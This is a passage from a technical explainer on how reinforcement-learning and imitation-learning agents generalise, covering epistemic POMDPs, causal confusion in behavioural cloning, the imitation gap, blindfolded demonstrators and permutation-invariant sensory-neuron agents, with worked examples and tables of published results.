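They illustrate this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the maps. In a new zoo, the map still shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot may misread it. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have been the better policy.

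Let D be the agent's training experience. Many environments M could have produced it, and Bayes' rule gives each a probability P(M | D). Ghosh and colleagues define a task called the epistemic POMDP, in which each episode uses an environment drawn at random from P(M | D), and the agent doesn't know which one. The full state is the pair (M, s), where s is the state within the environment, and the agent observes only s. They prove that a policy's expected return in this task equals its expected return at test time, provided that the prior probabilities of the environments were right. The policy that generalises best is therefore the optimal policy for this partially observable task.

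Under partial observability, an optimal policy may need memory or randomness, while an MDP always has an optimal policy that needs neither. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a game in which the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses what it is. Each wrong guess earns a reward of −1, and the agent keeps guessing until it is right. A standard deep Q-network learned to name the training pictures, but when it misjudged a new picture, it repeated the wrong guess at every step because its observation had not changed.

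Suppose an agent guesses what a new picture shows until it is right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess and a discount factor of 0.99. The picture is a shirt with probability 0.7 and a coat with probability 0.3. An agent that always guesses "shirt" has an expected penalty of 30, because it never recovers when it is wrong. An agent that guesses at random each time, choosing "shirt" about 60% of the time, has an expected penalty of about 0.9. An agent that remembers its first guess and switches if it was wrong has an expected penalty of only 0.3. All three could score perfectly on training pictures, where the answer is certain.

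In an essay of the same title, Ghosh (2021) gives a similar example with mazes. The agent sees the whole maze from above, so the shortest path is visible. If an agent with a memoryless policy misjudges a new maze and walks into a wall, it walks into the same wall again, because it can't use the failed move as evidence about the maze.

Memory helps only if the agent can learn from its mistakes. It can't in the two-door task, because the episode ends with its first choice. Suppose the wall pattern has matched the treasure in ten training levels, either because it always does or by luck. The ten matches multiply the odds in favour of "always" by 1,024. Following the wall becomes the better choice once the probability of "always" exceeds 0.8, so the agent should follow the lamp only if its prior odds that the wall always matches were below 1 to 256. The result depends heavily on the prior, and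 the theory would not show an agent that its prior had left out the possibility that the wall could change after training.

Computing P(M | D) exactly is impossible for most realistic tasks. Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with LEEP, an algorithm that trains several linked policies, each on a different sample of the training levels. They report that LEEP did better than PPO on unseen levels in four Procgen games.

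The argument may also explain why noisy observations and information bottlenecks can improve generalisation. They make training partially observable, so the agent has to learn behaviour that works when it is unsure of its situation. Ghosh and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because the uncertainty that noise creates need not match the agent's uncertainty about new levels. For example, learning to cope with a flickering screen gives an agent no practice at acting when it may have misread a map.

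## Imitation when demonstrator and learner see different things

An agent that learns by behavioural cloning copies a demonstrator's actions, so its designer has to consider both what the demonstrator sees when choosing an action and what the learner sees when predicting it. The learner may see something misleading that does not affect the demonstrator's choices, or it may lack information the demonstrator relies on. A designer can also deliberately hide information from the demonstrator, which sometimes makes the demonstrations more useful.

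### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive by copying a human. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the human's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but when it drives, the light stays off until it brakes.

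Suppose the driver brakes for ten consecutive steps in every hundred, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier. Copying the light gives the right action on 98 of the 100 steps, failing only when the driver starts or stops braking. A network that looked for pedestrians and was right 97% of the time would seem worse. But on the road, a car that copies the light never brakes, because it starts with its brake off and the light therefore stays off.

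In the two-door task, the wall pattern fails as a guide because the levels change. The brake light can fail as a guide even if the roads and pedestrians stay the same, because the learner's own actions now control it. Testing the network on demonstrations it was not trained on does not reveal the problem, since the demonstrator was driving in those too.

To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the observations in five tasks. In Pong and two other Atari games, they showed it as a small symbol on the screen. In two control tasks, they added it to the list of numbers the network received, and replaced it with random noise for the comparison group. Networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the comparison group or never matched it. In Pong, these networks predicted held-out demonstrations more accurately but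 scored lower when they played.

Memory can cause the same problem, because a record of recent observations often reveals recent actions. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which two networks learned to drive in a realistic video game, one with a history of the car's positions and one without. The network with the history predicted demonstrations better, but it drove 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other network, and had about twice as many collisions. Removing the history also discards useful information, such as the car's speed.

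### Finding the causes of an action

An observation with n separate features has 2ⁿ sets of features that might influence the demonstrator. De Haan and colleagues train one network to handle all of them. At each training step, they hide a random set of features and give the network an extra input that marks which ones are missing. The network therefore learns a policy for every combination, including one that uses the light and one that ignores it.

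The demonstrations alone cannot show which policy is right, so the next stage gathers new evidence. If a demonstrator is available, the researchers find the situations where the policies disagree most, such as a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is off, and ask what the demonstrator would do. Otherwise, they let different policies act and record the total reward for each episode. They then use linear regression to estimate how much using each feature raises or lowers the reward, and try the promising combinations of features more often.

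In the two control tasks, trying out policies identified the correct features and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. Asking the demonstrator also worked, and it took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which the demonstrator labels the situations the learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of labels in one task and tens of thousands in the other. In the Atari games, asking the demonstrator did not help, but trying out policies raised performance in Pong and one other game to the level of a comparable network trained without the symbol.

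The method needs features that separate causes from distractions. Atari images don't provide these, so de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to summarise each image in 30 or 50 numbers. In a further test, they mixed the inputs of the MountainCar control task with a fixed random rotation. This re-encoding loses no information, but it too made the task harder to learn. After 20 questions to the demonstrator, the reward was −165 with the mixed inputs and −140 with the original ones. They validated the method only in tasks where they had added the misleading feature themselves.

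Later methods need less new evidence but make stronger assumptions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading feature is the previous action, so its method can train entirely from recorded demonstrations. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues change the system's starting state to find which features to hide. Their method doesn't use rewards or ask the demonstrator new questions, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a feature that influenced the demonstrator.

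### The imitation gap

A learner can also fail because it lacks information the demonstrator has. In the tiger problem from the first section, an agent that listens hears correctly 85% of the time. Suppose the demonstrator can see through the doors, so it opens the safe one immediately, without listening. The safe door is on the left in half of the episodes and on the right in the other half. The learner can't see through the doors, so every episode looks the same to it at the start. It can best predict the demonstrator by choosing left or right with equal probability, so it opens the tiger's door half the time.

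A sensible agent with the learner's view would listen until one side had two more reports than the other. It would then open the safe door 97% of the time, after fewer than three reports on average. The learner never does this, however many demonstrations are recorded, because it imitates an informed demonstrator who has no reason to listen.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap. Let f(s) be the part of state s that the learner observes. They prove that, if the learner can represent any policy based on f(s), perfect imitation gives

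π_learner(o) = E[π_teacher(S) | f(S) = o].

The learner's action probabilities are the teacher's, averaged over all the situations that look like o to the learner. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a driving example in which the braking of the car in front is unobserved and affects the outcome. The clone accelerates at random, with probability 0.5.

Averaging does some harm even when the learner has useful evidence. In a version of the two-door task, the demonstrator knows where the treasure is and the learner sees only the lamp. In 90% of episodes, the demonstrator opens the door the lamp points to. A learner that reproduces these probabilities succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, while one that always takes its most likely action succeeds 90% of the time. Taking the most likely action does not help in the tiger problem, where the right first action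 has zero probability.

In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a line with its goal at one end. Suppose there are ten cells on each side, and the agent sees one cell in each direction. It should walk one way and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. An agent trained to imitate a teacher that knows where the goal is will instead step left or right at random until it sees an end of the line, and will need 91 steps on average.

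Weihs and colleagues measured the effect of the gap's size by training learners in a two-dimensional version of this task with teachers that could see different distances. Learners did almost as well as possible when their teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther. The widest gaps did not always give the worst results.

They also proposed a repair, ADVISOR, which adjusts how much the learner copies the teacher and how much it learns from reward in each situation. A second output of the learner's network is trained only to imitate the teacher. If its prediction differs from the teacher's choice by a KL divergence of d, copying receives the weight exp(−αd) and reward-based learning receives the rest. The constant α controls how quickly the weight on copying falls as d grows. At the start of the tiger problem, the imitating output would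 assign 50% to each door, so d would be large and the learner would rely more on reward.

The clearest result came from a task with several doors, which Weihs and colleagues designed to expose the gap between what the teacher and the learner know. One door opens only with a fixed code and gives a reward of 1. Of the others, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the best door changes each episode. The teacher knows which door is best and opens it at once. With four doors, a learner that copies the teacher without this knowledge would choose at random among the three without a code and average −2/3. The best score was −0.59 for imitation, 0 for reward alone, −0.17 for the usual combinations of imitation and reward, and 1 for ADVISOR. In a standard test of navigating to a given point, success was 77% with imitation, 79% with reward and 88% with ADVISOR.

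A similar problem can arise when a language model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, reports that the extra information lowered scores by up to a relative 17% for models that reason before answering. It argues that extra information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

### Learning to search from an expert that never searches

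Despite these problems, researchers often use informed experts. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) note in *To Distill or Decide?* that copying an informed expert takes less computation than reinforcement learning without the hidden information. An informed expert can also teach some kinds of search if the learner supplies the failed attempts.

Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, explain their method, ASTEROID, with a three-door room. The right door stays the same over several attempts. A plain clone of an expert who knows the right door picks a door at random each time and needs three attempts on average. ASTEROID lets this clone make an attempt, then records what the expert does in the same room. The next version of the learner trains to predict the expert's action from the record of the clone's attempt.

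If the clone tried the first door and failed, the expert goes to the second door in half of these rooms and the third door in the other half. The learner can't tell which kind of room it is in, but it learns that the expert never goes back to the first door. After another round of training, it can also learn what to do after two failures. It now needs an average of two attempts, even though the expert never searched. In general, the learner acts as though it had picked one possibility at random from those that still fit the evidence, a strategy known as posterior sampling.

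In Procgen mazes where the agent saw only a 3 × 3 area around itself, ASTEROID solved more levels than plain cloning and was about twice as fast. Poddar and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation to find and lift a cube using only the positions of a robot arm's joints and gripper, without camera images or touch sensing. On a physical arm, they report a 40% gain over cloning, though from only ten trials.

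ASTEROID cannot teach an action that the expert would never take in any state. In the three-door room, opening a door gathers information and might also succeed, so an informed expert opens each door in some rooms. In the tiger problem, listening only gathers information, so an informed expert never listens and the learner would never learn to listen. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

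### Blindfolding the expert

An expert that lacks the hidden information has to search for it, so its demonstrations can include actions such as listening. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) took this idea further by hiding information from the expert that the learner would have. They masked part of the expert's view but trained the learner on the complete images. In a maze game, for example, the person playing saw only the area near the mouse, while the learner saw the entire maze.

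Zisselman and colleagues hid part of the image from the demonstrator but showed the learner all of it, so the learner has enough information to work out what the demonstrator saw. The learner also needs memory, because a player who has just come back from a dead end should act differently from one who has just arrived at the same junction. The researchers therefore gave their learners recurrent networks.

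Their theorem bounds how much reward a clone loses on average compared with the best policy for each task. With probability at least 1 − 2δ over the training data, the loss is at most roughly

RH [ε_expert + ε_fit + √(I |A| log(|A|/δ) / m) + log(|Π| m/δ) / n].

R is the maximum reward per episode and H is the number of steps per episode, so RH accounts for the reward a wrong action could lose. The terms in the brackets have different causes.

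| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_expert | How often the demonstrator's action differs from the best one | A better demonstrator |
| ε_fit | How often the clone fails to match the training demonstrations | Better training |
| √(I \|A\| log(\|A\|/δ) / m) | Errors from seeing only m tasks | More tasks, or a demonstrator with less information about the task |
| log(\|Π\| m/δ) / n | Errors from seeing only n demonstrations of each task | More demonstrations per task |

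I is the mutual information between the task and the demonstrator's internal state when it chooses an action. |A| is the number of possible actions, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can represent. This bottleneck limits what the demonstrator knows, whereas the earlier ones limited the information in the learner's representation.

I and m appear in the third term as the ratio I/m, so either halving the task information or doubling the number of tasks reduces that term by about 29%. This equivalence holds only for the simplified form above. The fuller version in the proof has parts that shrink as m grows but do not depend on I, so adding tasks reduces some errors that a blindfold cannot reduce.

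The bound is also too loose to be much use for estimating the loss in practice. For a maze with 500 steps, four actions and 200 training levels, even I = 1 gives a third term of about 0.3 when δ = 0.05. Multiplying by H gives 148, but the loss cannot exceed 1 if success earns a reward of 1. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect blindfolds to help, but experiments are needed to test whether they do.

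### Mazes and pegs

Zisselman and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers to play the Procgen games Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese, and Heist, in which the player collects coloured keys that open locks on the way to a gem. Each volunteer played all 200 training levels of both games with and without a mask. The mask hid everything except a circle around the player, with a diameter of one-eighth of the screen's width in Maze and one-sixth in Heist.

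Clones of both groups scored about the same on the training levels, close to the maximum. On unseen levels of both games, clones of the blindfolded players kept improving as training went on, while clones of the ordinary players did worse and declined slightly.

Blindfolded players took longer to find the cheese, averaging 51.6 steps instead of 28.6, so their demonstrations contained more data. Zisselman and colleagues checked whether this explained the result by training another clone on additional ordinary demonstrations, using 100 levels of Maze for the comparison.

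| Demonstrations | Episodes | Total steps | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Ordinary, more episodes | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

Doubling the ordinary data added only 0.30 to the score, while blindfolding added 3.02. The standard deviation across ten training runs was below 0.5 in every case. Other researchers had earlier trained a clone on a million steps from a reinforcement learning agent playing 200 levels, and it scored 4.46. The clone trained on blindfolded data scored higher with about a tenth as many steps.

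The second experiment used a physical robot arm that inserts pegs into matching holes. Zisselman and colleagues operated the arm themselves, watching through cameras on its wrist. For the blindfolded demonstrations, software covered the hole in the live video, so the operator could not see which way to turn the peg and had to try different angles. The researchers trained the clones on two to five shapes and tested them on all ten. Clones of the blindfolded operator did better across the shapes, and their advantage was largest when there were few training shapes.

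The researchers also tried a less specific blindfold, which added random noise to every pixel of the operator's view. The cloned policies were trained on a square and a star, then tested on a plus and an ellipse as well. The entropy column measures how evenly the demonstrations spread over the peg's angles.

| Operator's view | Operator's success | Entropy | Square | Star | Plus (unseen) | Ellipse (unseen) |
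|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 3.17 | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 3.26 | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 3.39 | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 3.46 | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 3.52 | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

In the insertion attempts, the improvements from the mask and from moderate noise are too large to explain by chance. But the operators knew what the experiment was testing and could have changed their behavior in other ways when blindfolded. The maze results are less open to this objection because volunteers provided the demonstrations.

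### When the theorem's premises hold

The theorem assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic, always taking the same action after the same history. Twenty volunteers will not all turn the same way at a junction, and one person may turn differently the second time. Zisselman and colleagues expect that existing methods can extend the single-task part of the proof to demonstrators who vary. The part about moving to new tasks also simplifies if the demonstrator's internal state is deterministic, so human variation could weaken the bound.

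The theorem assumes finitely many actions. This holds for the games, where players choose among four or eight directions, but not for the robot arm, which can move and turn by any amount. Each bound grows with the number of actions, |A|, so dividing the arm's movements into ever finer steps would make the bounds useless. The peg experiment therefore shows that the method can work outside the conditions the theorem covers, but it doesn't test the theorem.

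The theorem's penalty for blindfolding the demonstrator is small only if the demonstrator can still solve the task by exploring. In Maze, a player who walks into a dead end can turn round, and in peg insertion, an operator who tries the wrong angle can turn the peg and try again. If reward depends only on reaching the goal within the time limit, ε_expert can be zero even for a demonstrator who takes a long route, but it is no longer zero if speed matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.75 after 28.6 steps and 0.60 after 51.6.

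The two-door task breaks this assumption completely, because the episode ends with the agent's first choice. A demonstrator who could see neither the lamp nor the wall would guess and be right half the time. In the game experiments, Zisselman and colleagues kept only successful demonstrations. Doing this in the two-door task would leave only the lucky guesses, which look exactly like demonstrations by someone who knows where the treasure is, so the blindfold would have no effect. In Maze, discarding failures probably matters much less if most players reach the cheese within 500 steps.

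### Less information or more varied behaviour

When demonstrators are blindfolded, their actions depend less on the details of the particular task, and their demonstrations cover more situations. Either change could help an agent trained to imitate the demonstrations on new tasks.

The first explanation is closest to the theorem. A player who sees the entire maze chooses a first step that depends on walls and cheese far away. To copy this, the clone has to learn to solve mazes from an image, and with 200 examples it may memorise them instead. A blindfolded player's first step depends only on the nearby walls, and later steps also depend on where the player has been. Rules such as "turn back at a dead end" apply in every maze. By the epistemic POMDP argument, such cautious behaviour also suits a clone that may misread a new maze.

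On the second explanation, blindfolded demonstrations help because they show how to recover from mistakes. Ordinary players rarely enter dead ends, so their clones have no examples of how to leave one. The control with extra ordinary episodes does not rule this out, because many of the extra steps probably retraced the same short routes. The peg results give the second explanation some support. Masking raised success even on the square and star, which the clone had already practised, and Zisselman and colleagues suggest that it helped the robot cope with changes in lighting and errors in its movements.

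Neither explanation fits the noise results by itself. As noise increased from 100 to 170, the operator had less information and tried more varied angles, but succeeded about as often. Both explanations predict that the clone should improve, but its success on the plus fell from 96% to 58%. This may be because noise creates a small imitation gap. The operator reacts to random specks that do not appear in the stored images, so some of the operator's actions look arbitrary to the learner. A mask avoids this because the learner can see what the operator saw.

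A direct test would be to ask players who can see the whole maze to take detours until their demonstrations cover as many positions as those of the blindfolded players. If clones of the two groups then did equally well, variety would be the better explanation. Starting ordinary players from random positions in each maze would also increase variety without hiding anything.

*Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) compared computer-generated experts that had different information. The learners, based on a model that navigates from video and written instructions, had to find as many objects of a given kind as possible within a limited number of steps. One expert knew where every object was. Another knew which kinds of room usually contain such objects, but had to enter a room to find out what was there. A third just went to unexplored areas. The table gives the average share of reachable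 objects found in ten unseen homes.

| Expert | Expert, 150 steps | Expert, 2,000 steps | Learner, 150 steps | Learner, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every object's location | 91.3% | 100.0% | 28.3% | 65.5% |
| Searches room by room | 45.7% | 98.0% | 31.6% | 72.7% |
| Explores for coverage | 24.4% | 93.8% | 25.6% | 68.5% |

The expert that searched room by room did worse than the fully informed expert but taught the learner better. The advantage was largest at 400 steps, 58.0% to 45.0%. The exploring expert also lacked the objects' locations, but its learner beat the fully informed expert's learner only at 2,000 steps, so hiding information was not enough to make an expert a good teacher. The 95% intervals were about seven percentage points either side, and the real uncertainty may be larger because there were only ten homes. Meher and colleagues point out that the fully informed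 expert planned between objects while the room-by-room expert planned between rooms, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of information.

### Choosing a blindfold

Zisselman and colleagues had to design a different mask for each task, and they leave finding the best one to future work. A mask that hides too little gives the demonstrator no reason to explore, while one that hides too much may make the demonstrator wander almost at random.

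The two successful masks each hid something that differed between tasks and that the demonstrator could safely discover by acting. Covering the player's surroundings in Maze would hide the corridors as well as the route, so the player could do little but bump into walls. In the tiger problem, a useful blindfold would hide what is behind the doors but let the demonstrator listen, because without the sound the demonstrator could only guess.

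A designer can check whether demonstrators still succeed and whether they take longer. In the peg experiment, this would have revealed that the heaviest noise was too much, but not that noise of up to 170 was also a problem, because the operator still succeeded 95% of the time at that level. A better check is to hold back a few training tasks and compare clones on those, although that requires collecting a set of demonstrations for each blindfold.

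## Shuffled inputs and permutation invariance

Shuffling changes which network input receives each reading but, unlike a blindfold, doesn't remove any readings. The input that used to receive a cart's speed might now receive a pole's angle. How much this harms an agent depends largely on how long each order lasts.

### How often the order changes

Suppose the agent in the two-door task receives two numbers at each step, each 0 or 1. One comes from the lamp and the other from a broken sensor whose output is random. For the first four steps, the lamp shows a test pattern of 0, 1, 0, 1. At the fifth step, it signals 0 for left or 1 for right, with 90% accuracy, and the agent chooses a door.

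If the order of the two numbers never changes, the agent can learn during training which one to follow. If the order changes only between episodes, the agent can look for the number that followed the test pattern. There is a 1 in 16 chance that the broken sensor followed it too, in which case the agent knows what the lamp is signalling only if the two numbers agree. If the order changes at every step, the test pattern doesn't help at the fifth step. The agent succeeds 90% of the time when the numbers agree and has to guess when they differ.

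| Order of the inputs | What the agent must infer after training | Best possible success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | 90% |
| Redrawn for each episode | Which input is the lamp, once per episode | 89% |
| Redrawn at every step | Which input is the lamp, at every step | 70% |

A fixed shuffle re-encodes the input, and some networks learn just as quickly with it. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that fully connected networks perform equally well after a random rotation of their inputs, and a shuffle is a special case of a rotation or reflection. A fixed shuffle should make learning harder for a convolutional network, which relies on neighbouring inputs being related.

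When the order of the inputs varies, an agent with many inputs cannot learn a separate policy for each order. Five inputs have 120 possible orders, but 28 inputs have about 3 × 10²⁹, and identifying one of those takes 98 bits. A designer can instead build a network whose output does not depend on the order, or train an agent on so many orders that it learns to work out orders it has not seen.

### Attention with a fixed query

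A function f is permutation invariant if f(x[s]) = f(x) for every input x and every reordering s. An ordinary network layer is not permutation invariant, because it ties each weight to a position in the input. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the readings 10, 20 and 30 give 5 + 6 + 6 = 17. In the order 30, 10 and 20, the same readings give 15 + 3 + 4 = 22.

Attention can attach the weights to the readings instead. Suppose there are three channels, and the network uses the same rule to compute a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each. It also has a query q, which does not depend on the observation. The output is

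y = σ(qk₁)v₁ + σ(qk₂)v₂ + σ(qk₃)v₃,

where σ turns the match between query and key into a weight. If the third channel now arrives first, followed by the first and second, the output is

σ(qk₃)v₃ + σ(qk₁)v₁ + σ(qk₂)v₂.

These are the same three terms, so the sum is the same. In the numerical example, a weight of 0.5 would go to the reading of 10 wherever it arrived, and the sum would stay at 17. The argument also works if σ is a softmax, because the total it divides by doesn't depend on the order either.

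The attention layer's queries must be fixed for its output to stay the same when the inputs are shuffled. In ordinary self-attention, each channel supplies both a query and a key, and the layer produces one output per channel. Shuffling the inputs therefore shuffles the outputs in the same way, which is called permutation equivariance. With a fixed set of queries, the number and order of the outputs don't depend on the number or order of the channels.

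Invariance alone does not make a network useful. An unweighted average of the readings is invariant, but the average of a cart's position and a pole's angle is little help in balancing the pole. The weights have to depend on what each channel measures, which the network must infer.

### The sensory-neuron agent

Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, built an agent that identifies its channels as it acts. At each step, it does the following:

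1. It splits the observation into channels. In control tasks, each channel is one number. In games, each is a patch of 6 × 6 pixels over the last four frames.
2. It passes each channel to a separate copy of one small network, along with the agent's previous action. The copies have the same weights. In control tasks, each copy is an LSTM, a recurrent network with its own memory of its channel. In games, each copy takes the differences between the four frames instead. The result is the channel's key.
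3. It uses the channel's current reading as its value.
4. It pools the values using attention with fixed queries. The result is a code of fixed length, such as 16 numbers for balancing a pole.
5. It passes the code to an ordinary policy network, which chooses the action.

If the rows of Q are the queries, and the rows of K and V are the keys and values of the channels, the code is

m = σ(QW_q(KW_k)ᵀ / √d) VW_v,

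where the W tables convert queries, keys and values to suitable sizes and d is the length of a converted query.

Because the copies are identical and their positions in the input carry no information, the agent can tell channels apart only by their readings. A reading of 0.3 at the start of an episode could represent almost any of the observed variables. Readings over several steps can help distinguish them, because a cart's velocity responds to a push at once while its position changes gradually.

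The previous action helps the agent tell apart channels that behave alike. Tang and Ha give the example of a legged robot, whose joint readings have the same range and change in similar patterns. If the agent knows which motor it has just driven, it can look for the channel that responded. This works because the order of the actions stays fixed. The agent cannot handle shuffled actions, which Tang and Ha expect would require feedback such as reward.

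The three-channel derivation guarantees that the agent behaves the same under any channel order that stays fixed for a whole episode. It does not cover a change partway through, when each copy's memory holds the history of a channel that the copy no longer receives. The agent then has to identify the channels again, and how well it does so has to be tested experimentally.

### Shuffled and noisy channels

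Tang and Ha first tested the agent on a difficult version of a task in which a cart must swing up a pole. The task has five inputs: the cart's position and velocity, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and the pole's angular velocity. They averaged scores over 1,000 episodes. For the tests with ten inputs, they trained a separate ordinary network on two copies of each reading, while the sensory-neuron agent had trained with only five.

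| Inputs | Ordinary network | Sensory-neuron agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five, original order | 593 | 472 |
| Five, shuffled | 38 | 471 |
| Ten, each reading twice | 593 | 471 |
| Ten, five readings and five of noise | 137 | 461 |

The sensory-neuron agent scores 20% less than the ordinary network on unaltered inputs, which Tang and Ha attribute to the steps it spends identifying channels. But shuffling the inputs doesn't lower its score, and adding five channels of noise lowers it very little. To help the agent handle the extra channels, Tang and Ha halved the code by hand in both tests with ten inputs, because more inputs make the pooled sums larger.

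The 16-number code seems to lose some of the information in the observation. A linear model fitted to the code explained 62% of the variance in the cart's velocity, but only 35% for its position and 23% for the sine of the pole's angle. As with other probes, a low figure does not prove that the information is missing.

Their second task was to control the eight joints of a simulated four-legged "ant" using 28 inputs. An ordinary network scored 2,700 with its inputs in order and 232 with them shuffled. The sensory-neuron agent scored 2,576 with shuffled inputs. In this and three other tasks, Tang and Ha then reshuffled the inputs at regular intervals within an episode, which the agents had not trained for.

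| Steps between reshuffles | Cart-pole | Ant | Pong | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |
| 100 | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| 200 | 318 | 2,493 | −2 | 774 |
| 500 | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| No reshuffle | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |

An architecture that is exactly invariant to input order can still fail badly when the order keeps changing. When the inputs are reshuffled every 200 steps, the ant loses only 3% of its score, even with four reshuffles in a 1,000-step episode, but the cart-pole agent loses a third. This is probably because the ant can stumble for a few steps and keep walking, while a fallen pole has to be swung up again. Brief errors also matter in Pong, where each missed ball loses a point.

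### Shuffled and missing patches

In Pong, the agent receives 196 patches of the screen in a random order. Tang and Ha trained it by behavioural cloning, using demonstrations from an agent that saw the normal screen. It consistently reached the maximum score of 21.

They arranged the pooled code as a 20 × 20 grid and passed it to a convolutional network, which worked better than a fully connected one. The fixed queries give each cell of the grid a permanent place, so the attention layer could learn to arrange unordered patches in a useful layout. The policy benefited from having a spatial layout even though the original one was lost.

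The agent can also play with patches of the screen missing, because attention accepts any number of channels. Tang and Ha trained agents with different fractions of the patches removed and tested each agent with other fractions removed. Agents performed worse with more patches missing. An agent trained with 80% of the patches missing rarely beat its opponent under those conditions, but it achieved a fair result when it saw the whole screen, so what it had learned carried over to the added patches.

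### New backgrounds in CarRacing

For CarRacing, Tang and Ha put the new layer in front of their earlier patch-selecting agent. They trained the combined agent on the usual green background, then replaced the grass with four images. They compared it with the patch-selecting agent alone and with a version that used NetRand, a method that randomly alters colours and textures during training.

| Background | Patch-selecting agent | With NetRand | With sensory-neuron layer |
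|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 901 | 885 | 801 |
| KOF | −81 | −51 | 646 |
| Mt. Fuji | −57 | 709 | 503 |
| Ukiyoe | −107 | 656 | 661 |
| DS | −56 | 122 | 171 |

The patch-selecting agent fails on every new background. The agent with the sensory-neuron layer averages 495 over the four images, compared with 359 for NetRand, but most of this advantage comes from one image. NetRand does better on another, and the difference on the remaining two is small compared with the variation between episodes.

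Tang and Ha suspect that the layer learned to remove irrelevant information before it reached the policy. They found that the patches receiving the most attention lay along the edges of the road, both before and after shuffling. But the experiment doesn't establish that permutation invariance was responsible, because the new layer also introduced an extra stage of attention and keys based on changes between frames. A fair test would give the same layer the position of each patch.

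Identifying patches by how they change also affected the car's steering. At first, the car jittered left and right even on straight roads. Tang and Ha suspect the jitter helped the agent, because a steady course produced little change between frames for it to use. They stopped the jitter by averaging the code over time.

### The cost of training

The sensory-neuron agent is small but takes a lot of computation to train. *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports 913 parameters for the cart-pole version and 2,504 for the ant. Tang and Ha, who did not try to minimise the number of episodes, trained the agent with an evolutionary method that ran 4,096 episodes per generation. Cart-pole took 14,000 generations, or about 57 million episodes, and three days on 256 processors. The ant took five days and CarRacing took ten.

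Behavioural cloning needs less hardware because it can start from an ordinary trained policy. Training on a single graphics processor took one day for Pong and five for the ant. But an ant clone with the same small network as the evolved agent scored only 2,034, with large variation between episodes. Adding a layer and widening the others raised the score to 2,579. Copying a policy that relied on fixed input positions seems to need more capacity than learning an invariant one from reward.

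Performance also depended on patch size. Patches of 6 × 6 pixels worked well and 4 × 4 worked to some extent, but single pixels failed. Smaller patches mean more channels and a larger table of attention weights, and each patch contains less information to identify it by.

Muzaffar and colleagues tried to speed up training by changing the keys to

K′ = K² + 2K + Q|1 + K|.

This lets the attention weights depend on the keys in a more complicated way. The network still applies the same rule to every channel, so it remains permutation invariant. The change raised the number of parameters to 998 for cart-pole and 3,428 for the ant. The table gives the training time on one workstation, followed by each agent's score when the new version had converged.

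| Task | Days, original | Days, new keys | Score, original | Score, new keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 6 | 2 | 265 | 512 |
| Ant | 36 | 9 | 327 | 2,582 |
| CarRacing | 73 | 25 | 383 | 827 |
| Pong | 16 | 2 | −21 | 21 |

The scores exaggerate the difference because they were measured when the original agent was only partway through its training. Muzaffar and colleagues claim faster learning, not better final performance, and their final scores are close to those of Tang and Ha. Training time did not always fall as much as the number of iterations. In CarRacing, iterations fell from 4,000 to 700, but each took about twice as long.

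### Learning from many scrambled tasks

An ordinary network can also learn to cope with scrambled inputs if it trains on too many differently scrambled tasks to memorise. It then has to learn in context, using the examples in its current input to improve its answers without changing its weights.

Kirsch and colleagues studied when this happens, using the MNIST handwritten digits. For each task, they drew a random matrix, multiplied every image by it, and reassigned the ten labels at random. A 7 might become a pattern of grey noise with the label 3. A random square matrix is almost always reversible, so the scrambled images keep the original information, but the network isn't given the matrix. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, received a series of images with their labels and predicted the label of the next image. The labelled examples serve the same purpose as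 the flash that showed the two-door agent what the lamp's colours meant.

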